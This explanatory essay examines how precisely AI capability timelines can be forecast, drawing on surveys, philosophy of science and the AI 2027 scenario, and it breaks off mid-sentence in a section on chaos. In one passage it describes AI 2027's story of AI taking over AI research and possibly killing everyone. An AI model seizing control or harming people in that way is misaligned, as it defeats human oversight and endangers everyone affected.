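# How precisely AI capabilities and timelines can be forecast

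## What AI forecasts predict, and what makes a system open

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world, and how fast it will improve. Forecasters call an estimate of the date a timeline. Researchers produce timelines by surveying experts, pooling the guesses of many forecasters, extending measured trends, and modelling how ability depends on computing power. Governments, investors and AI companies use the results to plan.

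In 2020, the median forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) was about 2070 on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of thousands of forecasters. By early 2026, it was about 2033. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation.

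An estimate that shifts by 37 years in about six years may never have been very precise. Part of the problem is what people mean by AGI. Another part is that AI development is an open system, meaning that it is subject to influences that no model of it fully specifies. How much precision a forecast needs also depends on whether it is used to test a theory or to guide a decision.

### How a forecast states a date

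The simplest timeline is a point forecast, a single year such as 2030. Careful forecasters usually give a probability distribution instead, over the years in which the event might happen.

In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord examined one such distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It was Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a research group known for predicting early dates. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach that level by then. His median was 2030, meaning he thought it as likely to happen before that year as after it. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, which left a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

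This distribution is heavily skewed. The early end of the interval is about three years before the median, while the late end is more than twenty years after it. Most timelines have this shape because a given kind of AI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive almost arbitrarily late.

Giving only the year "2030" leaves out the forecast's long tail. Ord thinks nearly everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, when Kokotajlo meant that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. The same distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Under that distribution, someone who prepared only for the likeliest term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

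A distribution also records what one person thought at one time. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, put the chance of this kind of AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's old interval included dates that early, but his old median, quoted alone, would not have shown that.

### What the date is a date of

The narrowest target is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median expert expected a model to reach 80%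 success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster (a generalist with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The advantage of such forecasts is that people will eventually be able to check them against a published number.

A capability is harder to define precisely, because it concerns real work. The AI Futures Project forecasts an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasting this from METR's time horizons requires a judgement about how long a horizon is enough. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from tasks of three years to tasks of one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Together with a faster estimated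 trend and some new data, the change brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than the work people do. He reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing much shorter horizons on real tasks than the benchmark trend implies. People who agree about every score on METR's chart can therefore still disagree by years about when AI will replace programmers.

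Deployment comes later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in everyday products and workflows, and when it has measurable effects on society. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

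In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and co-authors (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run baseline.

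People can also disagree about the technology while holding similar views of its consequences. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among staff, 91% thought it likely that an AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Yet both groups drew a very similar link between AI doing their own job and higher unemployment.

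Takeoff, the period in which AI progress accelerates because AI does much of the research, is a different sort of target because it concerns speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely AI was to progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. An accurate date for automated coding would not settle this question, since research also involves managing ambiguous goals and waiting to learn whether an improvement worked.

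### How the wording moves the date

A small change of wording can move a forecast by decades, even when the target seems to stay the same. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

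Sarma and colleagues reasonably use this 69-year gap to show how much definitions matter. They also explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording counts against that explanation, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

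Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. Considering concrete cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task", or considered adoption despite the instruction. On this evidence, the 69-year gap mostly reflects how people answer questions and is a poor estimate of how long jobs will last after it becomes possible to automate them. The dates by which respondents gave a 10% chance of automation are much closer together, at 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

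The format of the answer also matters. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities. On the every-task question, the fixed-date format produced even odds 34 years away, and the fixed-probability format produced even odds 17 years away. Grace and colleagues could not tell which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the well-known 2047 estimate depends partly on that choice.

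A newer round of the survey moved both dates earlier, but most of the gap between them remains. Respondents answered in December 2024, and the results came out only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the even-odds dates are now 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the survey drew its names. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task figures much more widely than the occupation figures, so readers are far more likely to have seen the earlier date.

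### Closed and open systems

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the kind of system forecasters are trying to predict.

In a closed system, the same cause reliably produces the same result. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar gave three conditions for this in *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975). Outside influences must be absent or constant. The parts of the system must keep the same internal structure, so that they respond the same way each time. And the parts must keep combining in the same way to produce the behaviour of the whole. If any of these conditions fails, a regularity that held last year can break next year, even if the theory behind it is sound. Bhaskar thought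 such closure was rare outside astronomy and the laboratory, where experimenters work hard to create it.

Physicists use "open" in another sense, to describe a system that exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings. The Sun, Earth and Moon are open in this sense because the Sun emits both, but they are close enough to closed for someone predicting the next eclipse. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes notes that people often treat a card game as a model closed system because everyone knows which cards are in the deck, but that this assumes honest dealing. If a player cheats, the game is open for anyone calculating the odds, even in a room sealed against heat and air, which a physicist would call closed.

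Systems can be more or less open. An eclipse involves three bodies whose sizes do not change over any period that matters, and astronomers have watched them for millennia, so they can predict an eclipse to the minute. Tomorrow's weather depends on far more. Small differences in the starting conditions grow, and inputs such as solar radiation vary. Forecasters therefore give probabilities, and when Oreskes wrote, "long-range" meant three to five days or a little more. Their forecasts are as good as they are because weather happens daily. The US National Weather Service was then issuing some 10 million forecasts a year, and every miss was a chance to adjust the model. Some features of an open system are also quite predictable. Forecasters can give the average temperature of next January with some confidence, because it depends mainly on the Earth's orbit and tilt.

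A national economy meets none of Bhaskar's conditions. Droughts and foreign wars disturb it from outside, firms and households learn and so react differently to the same price, and governments change the rules that connect them. Economists also get far fewer chances to learn from a wrong forecast. Oreskes cites the political scientist William Ascher, who compared predicted returns on development projects with the actual returns. In most cases the return was lower than forecast, and below the minimum the funding agency required to fund the project.

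AI development is much more like the economy than the weather, and it fails Bhaskar's second condition in an unusual way, because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to imply that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot properly check METR's figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

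A miss like that could mean that the model was wrong or that something improbable happened, and in an open system it is hard to tell which. Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal, in work summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, distinguish errors that more data or better models would remove from random errors that cannot be modelled. They argue that in open, changing systems, nobody can know whether better predictions are possible unless the predictions are already perfect. Sceptics make the stronger claim that openness rules out prediction altogether, which does not follow from the definition of an open system alone.

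### What acts on AI progress from outside

Money is the most obvious outside influence. Training a leading model is expensive, and Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit among the possible causes of another AI winter, a period when research advances slow. In 2026, demand had the opposite effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues described a surge in the use of coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, and revenue from such use helps pay for the next model.

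Chips come from a few suppliers, and governments control their export. Writing in 2026, Ord thought that by 2035 US export controls might well have backfired by pushing China to build a strong chip industry of its own. He also thought an invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Electricity is another limit, because a data centre whose grid connection comes a year late can't train models that year, however good its chips are.

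Discoveries are the hardest influence to put into a model, because a forecaster who could describe one in advance would already have made it. In early 2017, nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. The transformer, the design they run on, did not yet exist, so no trend line drawn then could have included a term for it.

Mother Jones reported that requirements for independent audits of AI companies were slowly taking shape during 2026, in state laws and in agreements with the White House. Incidents can speed up regulation. In January 2026 Moltbook, a social network for more than a million AI agents, drew wide public attention before security researchers found that its databases were exposed and that humans were directing much of the agents' activity. That episode was fairly harmless, but a serious one could cause the public backlash that Sarma and colleagues also list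 among the possible causes of a stall, and investors would react.

Forecasters mostly deal with these influences by assuming some of them away. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the every-task question to suppose that science continues without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement persist. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI able to take over AI research from the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Companies had already paused some of their work in 2026. Forecasters who make such assumptions treat the system as closed, much as a physics exercise leaves out friction. Their published dates don't include the chance that the assumptions fail, so anyone who wants to know when the event will actually happen has to account for that chance too.

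## Forecasts that test theories and forecasts that guide decisions

A timeline forecast that assumes nobody will slow AI down can test a theory of how AI progresses under that condition, but it is an incomplete guide to what to prepare for. In *Prediction in science and policy*, Sarewitz and Pielke (1999) argued that scientists and officials often confuse these two uses of prediction.

Scientists have long used predictions to test their theories. A physicist isolates a pendulum or an electron, works out how it always behaves, and compares the result with new observations. Such predictions need not be about the future. Cosmologists say that their theories predict dark matter, for example, which has always been there if it exists. Officials usually want forecasts about a particular time and place to help them make decisions. A mayor wants to know which flood plain will flood, on what day and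 how badly, not just that floods are more likely there than on hillsides. Such a forecast can save lives even if it adds nothing to our understanding of floods.

Sarewitz and Pielke thought people trusted forecasts meant to guide decisions largely because forecasts meant to test theories had worked so well in physics. By 1998, the US Congress had given more than $13 billion to a research programme whose main aim was to predict climate change for policymakers. The science had improved a great deal, but the political argument about what to do had not eased and had probably got worse. Meanwhile, scientists received funding, and politicians could point to the research as action while they put off harder decisions. The example shows that good science doesn't always settle a political dispute, though politicians might have delayed just as long without the forecasts.

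Oreskes similarly distinguishes model testing from forecasting by how long people must wait for the answer. Scientists can learn from a short-term prediction because they can check it. The US Department of Energy forecast how much radioactive material would leak from a proposed waste store at Yucca Mountain ten thousand years from now. Nobody will ever check that forecast, so scientists will learn nothing from it. It could still be useful, because a high figure might lead officials to change the design or abandon the site.

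An AI forecast for 2030 is near enough to check, but governments may have to act on it long before then. People therefore use the same forecast both to test theories and to guide decisions, and it is easy to judge it for one use by the standard that suits the other.

### What a missed prediction refutes

A theory rarely implies an observation by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, which are all the other things that must be true for the prediction to follow, such as that the instruments work and nothing outside interferes. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the observation, then:

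(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O doesn't happen, at least one of the statements in the bracket is false, but no one can work out which by logic alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

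When Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, astronomers realised that the stars should appear to shift position over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. They looked for it, found none, and many rejected the theory. Oreskes explains that their auxiliary assumptions were wrong. They had assumed that the stars were fairly close and that their instruments could detect the shift, but the stars are so far away that nobody measured a parallax until 1838.

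A more recent case is closer to AI forecasting. *How Earth Science Has Become a Social Science* (Oreskes, 2015) describes a groundwater model of central Arizona that hydrologists had fitted to 41 years of data. It failed almost as soon as they used it. Water levels had been falling as people pumped more and more, and the modellers assumed this would continue. But around the time the hydrologists built the model, people began to pump less, so levels mostly fell by less than predicted and in some places rose. The modellers' mistake was about people's behaviour rather than the physics of groundwater. Oreskes speculates that pressure on the water supply prompted both the model and the cutback.

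Forecasts of AI progress depend on many assumptions like that one. Suppose a theory implies that time horizons will double every four months, but a year later the best published horizon has grown more slowly. The theory may be wrong, or the company with the best model may have kept it in-house, the testers may have given the models poor tools, or investors may have cut funding.

In pure logic, anyone can save any theory this way, but probabilities limit how far they can reasonably do it. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and, independently, gives the auxiliary assumptions as a group an 80% chance. Suppose too that a miss can't happen if both are true, and otherwise happens half the time. After a miss, this person should lower the theory to 17% and the assumptions only to 67%. Someone who starts with 80% on the theory and 50% on the assumptions should still give the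 theory 67% after the same miss. Neither has made a mistake. This is one reason why a disappointing year for AI can convince a sceptic that a trend has broken while a trend modeller blames the tests.

A correct prediction can be weaker evidence than it looks, because false theories sometimes make true predictions. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits many decades later. Ptolemaic astronomers achieved this accuracy by adding epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones, to match their observations. If a modeller can keep adjusting a model until it fits the data, the model can't fail, so the fit is little evidence that the model is right.

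### What makes a good test

A good test of a theory is one it could easily have failed. The prediction should be narrow, dated, and unlikely to come true if a rival theory is right. *A new framework for teaching scientific reasoning to students from application-oriented sciences* similarly teaches students to assess a prediction's precision, how surprising it is, and its "singularity", which means that it is one prediction and not several joined together. When a bundle of predictions fails, it is hard to know what to conclude about any one of them.

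Forecasters should also fix their predictions before they see the results. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters in principle. John Maynard Keynes thought it did not, because the logical relation between a theory and evidence is the same no matter when the evidence is found. There is still a strong practical case for it, since outsiders can rarely tell how much a forecaster adjusted a model to fit the past.

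Even a well-designed test can take a long time to give a clear result. Suppose theory A is that time horizons double every 4 months, theory B is that they double every 7 months, and the best model today has a horizon of one hour. Suppose also that measurement error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one doubling, so that about two-thirds of readings fall between half and twice the true value.

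After t months, A predicts t/4 doublings and B predicts t/7, so the gap between them is

d = t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28 doublings.

If the reading falls exactly where A predicts, it is d standard deviations from B's prediction. The reading is then exp(d²/2) times as probable under A as under B, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

| Months | Horizon if A is true | Horizon if B is true | Gap in doublings | Likelihood ratio for A |
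|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.64 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.29 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 10.8 hours | 2.57 | 27 to 1 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 35 hours | 3.86 | 1,700 to 1 |

After one year, a result that matches A's prediction perfectly favours A by only about 2.3 to 1, so someone who began undecided should think A about 70% likely. After two years the ratio is about 27 to 1, and the same person should be at about 96%. The ratio rises this much because it grows exponentially with the square of the gap between the predictions, and the gap has doubled by the second year.

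Even if A is true, measurement error gives the one-year reading about a 26% chance of falling closer to B's prediction, and the two-year reading about a 10% chance. The calculation treats the starting horizon as known exactly. If the first reading has as much error as the later one, the ratios drop to about 1.5 to 1 after one year and 5 to 1 after two.

Testing more models would help. If four equally capable models had independent measurement errors, testing them all after one year would be as informative as testing a single model after two years. But researchers often test different models on the same tasks, so if the longest tasks are unusually easy for AI, all four measurements will be too high.

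### What makes a good guide

A forecast meant to guide a decision should cover options that someone actually has and give some idea of what would happen under each. It should also take into account how much harm each kind of error would do. Preparing for a flood that never comes usually does much less harm than failing to prepare for one that does, so it is more useful for a town to know how high the water could plausibly rise than to know its most likely peak.

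Such a forecast can be very useful even if it doesn't test a theory. Suppose a regulator needs four years to train inspectors and wants them ready before AI can do a software task that takes a person a 40-hour week. If AI's horizon is now one hour, that point is about 21 months away under theory A and about 37 months away under theory B. The regulator is already late under either theory and should start now. Knowing that the point is about three years away or less is precise enough for this decision, and waiting to find out which theory is right would only add to the delay.

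A fairly accurate forecast can still lead to disastrous decisions. In spring 1997, the US National Weather Service issued two outlooks for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota. One put the crest at 47.5 feet, assuming average temperatures and no more rain or snow, and the other put it at 49 feet, allowing for more. Residents added a margin and prepared for 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused between $1 billion and $2 billion in damage.

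As a test of flood science, the higher outlook was fairly good, at only about 10% too low. But flood defences that are three feet too low do not prevent most of the damage. The scientists understood how uncertain their figures were and added disclaimers, but local officials treated the figures as facts. Oreskes suggests that the outcome might have been very different if the Weather Service had told people to prepare for unprecedented flooding. She is probably right that this would have alarmed them more, but they would still have had to decide how high to build. A range with an upper end that reflected the scientists' uncertainty might have helped them more than either that warning or the original figures.

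The two uses can also conflict. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the forecast has guided their decisions well but can no longer test the theory behind it.

### Adequate for which purpose?

Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Asking whether it is true rarely helps, because modellers usually know it isn't. They leave things out deliberately, sometimes to learn what difference the missing part makes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recount that Caswell made a similar point in 1976, comparing models to hammers and screwdrivers, which people design for particular jobs.

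Parker calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate in a type of situation if using it in such situations is very likely to achieve the purpose. A forecaster who names the right year by luck has a model that is adequate only in the single instance. Anyone choosing whose forecast to rely on next needs a model that meets the more demanding standard of adequacy in a type of situation.

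Adequacy also depends on who is using the model, their method and their circumstances. Parker gives the example of equations that are very accurate but too complex for their users to find the explanation in them. Climate scientists already judge their models by purpose. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some recent models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

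Sometimes researchers can't test a model directly. Parker discusses a computer model that researchers used to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They couldn't wait until 2100 to see whether it worked, so they checked whether it reproduced past water levels well enough and whether it responded to changes, such as different dikes, in ways experts found plausible. It also had to be fast enough to explore many policies within a five-year planning programme. Indirect tests like these provide weaker evidence than direct ones, especially if the future differs a lot from the conditions in which researchers ran them.

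One objection to Parker's view is that it requires more knowledge than anyone can have. Nobody can be sure, for example, that a climate model will predict change many decades ahead to within a stated margin. The philosopher Joel Katzav would therefore ask only whether climate models reveal real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes that people have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. Her reply is convincing and applies equally to AI. A model that can't predict when AI will automate research may still reveal a way it could happen that governments had not considered.

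Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who make a data model are not the people who use it. AI forecasts have the same difficulty, because a few specialists make them and then investors, journalists and officials use them for purposes the specialists may never hear about.

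Users also differ in what they care about. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, see adequacy for purpose as a way for scientific assessment to take people's values and practical goals into account. A government that fears being caught unprepared might reasonably prefer a forecast that is more likely to be too early than too late. A scientist trying to work out which theory is right should not share that preference, because the scientist's purpose is accuracy. Judging forecasts by their purpose therefore does not require giving up on truth.

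Distinguishing forecasts that test theories from forecasts that guide decisions gives forecasters an easy excuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can say it was made for another purpose. As a remedy, Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, sensibly recommends stating the model's purpose, the criteria for success and the context before testing it.

### The two readings of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is an example of a forecast whose writers and readers had different purposes. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do.

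Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when the group started writing but had moved to 2028 by the time they published. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author asked whether they really thought things would move so fast and answered "sort of no". They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that almost nobody associated with the scenario expected events to move as fast as it described.

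Lifland, another co-author, explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thought working through specific hypotheses was valuable even when any given one was unlikely. Added detail lowers the probability sharply, since a story with 20 independent developments, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being right throughout.

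The most likely story also tends to include too few setbacks. If ten independent setbacks each have a 10% chance of happening, the most likely single story contains none of them, but there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen. Since setbacks mostly cause delay, events in a story without any will usually happen earlier than they do in reality.

Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as a dated prediction, with some reason. The year was in the title, the scenario came with research supplements and simulation code, and the change in Kokotajlo's median was in a footnote. In another footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the authors denied mixing prediction with recommendation and said they hoped the events would not happen. A reader could fairly conclude that the scenario was a prediction of some kind, and the authors have since graded parts of it against what happened.

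Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks the misunderstanding did damage. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, written after Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, Marcus again called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He charged that the United States had based its entire national AI policy on an idea that never had a sound basis. He noted that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario and that many of its points had resonated in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry to learn that the date had moved.

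This is good evidence that people in the White House knew about *AI 2027* and that at least one of them had taken the date seriously, but weak evidence that policy depended on it. Marcus doesn't identify a decision that officials would have made differently, and companies and investors had their own reasons to expect rapid progress. He is right that events were very unlikely to unfold exactly as *AI 2027* described, but Lifland would agree, and the same is true of any detailed story. Marcus also claims that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, but a change in one forecaster's dates is far too little to establish that, and Kokotajlo has since moved those dates earlier again.

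In his essay for Forethought, Ord puts more of the blame on how people understand a forecast that names a single year. He says most people take the year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. Because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, he expects some people to dismiss its authors, and perhaps the wider community worried about AI, if 2027 passes without incident.

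Ord also thinks that single dates make people seem to disagree when they may not. He believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years, as people who worry about AI tend to stress, and that it will more likely take 10 or 20, as more conservative commentators stress.

By Parker's standard, *AI 2027* may well be adequate for showing specialists one way events could go, and the exact year matters little for that. It is a poor test of a theory because it combines so many predictions. For officials, it was a risky guide to timing because its most prominent feature was one early date, and the qualification was in a footnote. Several scenarios with different dates would have been harder to mistake for a prediction, although fewer people would probably have read them.

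## Why sceptics say open systems cannot be forecast with known error

Sceptics argue that nobody can know how far wrong a forecast of an open system is likely to be. This objection is more basic than the complaint that a forecast like *AI 2027* can mislead readers even if it is done well. A forecaster may give an 80% interval, but if the underlying model leaves out something important, the truth may fall inside such intervals much less than 80% of the time. Sceptics give four main arguments for this view, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

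### Popper on knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper used the word historicism for the belief that history follows a course that people can discover and foretell. Marxism was one of his main targets. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

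1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is the key step, as a critical discussion in Mises Wire notes. Popper defended it by arguing that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He thought the same was true of a society of researchers, because pooling what they know now doesn't tell them what they will learn next year.

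On this argument, AI is one of the hardest things to forecast, because better models come largely from very recent discoveries. New knowledge also affects how many people will live in France in 2040, but to a lesser degree.

The premise is convincing about the content of discoveries but much less so about their rate. Someone who has watched a friend do the crossword every morning can predict, without knowing any of the answers, that she will finish today's within an hour. Similarly, a forecaster might predict, without knowing which new technique will make it possible, that AI models will manage tasks twice as long by next spring. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Most AI timelines are conditional in this way.

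However, the rate can depend on the content. Suppose AI progress comes from many small, independent discoveries, and researchers make 100 of them in an average year. In about two years out of three, the number will be between 90 and 110, so progress will be quite steady. Now suppose the next stage requires one particular breakthrough, which is equally likely to come at any moment and takes ten years on average. The 80% interval for its arrival runs from about one to about 23 years away. A forecaster could therefore be precise in the first case but not in the second, and we can't determine from Popper's logic which case AI development resembles more.

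Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a bigger problem for AI forecasters. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend occurs in a particular place and period and continues only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, explains that people rarely know everything a trend depends on, so they can't say how long it will last. The further ahead they forecast, the more likely one of those conditions is to change.

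History also happens only once. Popper, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, says that watching one caterpillar develop, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. AI researchers are somewhat better placed, because they have trained many models and seen how performance changed with more computing power. But nobody has yet seen AI take over AI research from people, so anyone forecasting takeoff has no earlier case to learn from.

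### Models that nobody can validate

A forecaster can model what drives a trend instead of just extrapolating it, but then has to show that the model is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that this is impossible for models of any natural system. Most of their examples came from groundwater and nuclear waste, but they thought the same was probably true of many economic models.

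Verifying a model means showing that it is true. Oreskes and her co-authors give the example of a woman who says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete, and nobody can list in advance everything that such a statement leaves out. A model of a natural system is incomplete in the same way. Its mathematics may be provably correct, but the modellers must still estimate its inputs and decide what to leave out.

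People can fairly call a computer program valid if it has no detectable faults. But the US Department of Energy defined validation as showing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which Oreskes and colleagues say nobody can do.

Models that fit the same data can give very different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks that a measure of AI ability will keep growing exponentially, and another thinks it will follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first but levels off at a ceiling. Let u be the exponential curve's value divided by that ceiling. The standard S-curve (the logistic) is then at u/(1 + u) of the ceiling, so the exponential forecast is 1 + u times as high. When u is 5%, the forecasts differ by only 5%, which is probably too little to detect. Six doublings later, u is 3.2 and the exponential forecast is 4.2 times as high as the S-curve forecast.

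Modellers often try to deal with this by fitting a model to half of their data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fits the second half badly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the supposed test becomes part of the fitting. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the predictions were accurate, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it had changed in ways they had not expected.

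Adding detail to a model does not always improve it either. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which a more realistic model is harder to test. Each new variable adds uncertainty about how well the modellers have measured it and how it interacts with everything else. She cites a 1973 study in which O'Neill found that adding variables to ecological models reduced systematic bias but made the predictions less certain, because the variables brought their own measurement errors.

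A trend line for AI time horizons needs only a starting level and a doubling time, and a few years of results may clearly show that it is wrong. A model that also includes investment, chip supply and the share of research that AI does is more realistic. But its builders must estimate many more numbers from the same short history, and they can adjust any of them after a wrong forecast.

Symons and Boschetti, in *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, reply that critics like Oreskes set too high a standard. People who have to make decisions can't wait for a perfect model, so a model is useful to them if it predicts better than the alternatives. They think a model has predictive power if it lets people rule out some possible futures. Residents of El Paso, Texas, can be very confident that their pipes won't freeze on a particular day next August, even though nobody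 can forecast that day's exact temperature. Geophysicists can't say when a large earthquake will strike, but they know roughly where to expect one, which is enough to decide where buildings need expensive reinforcement.

Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful for guiding further study. Symons and Boschetti answer that even this use depends on prediction. A pilot can learn from a flight simulator only if the simulator predicts fairly well how a real plane would behave.

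This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unvalidated models are useless, but it doesn't tell forecasters how large their errors are. Symons and Boschetti assume that a model represents its subject well before they analyse its errors, and they admit that a thorough sceptic would say this begs the question. People in El Paso can also look back at many past Augusts, while AI forecasters have a much shorter record, although it may still let them rule some things out. They can be more confident that AI will improve next year than that it will improve at a particular rate.

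### Chaos and models of the wrong form

Even a perfect model has limited use if small errors in its inputs grow quickly. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Physicists measure how fast they move apart with a number called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If a forecaster's initial error is δ, then after time t it has grown to about δ exp(λt). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error that its user can tolerate. Setting δ exp(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the predictability horizon:

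t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If the forecaster halves the initial error, the horizon becomes
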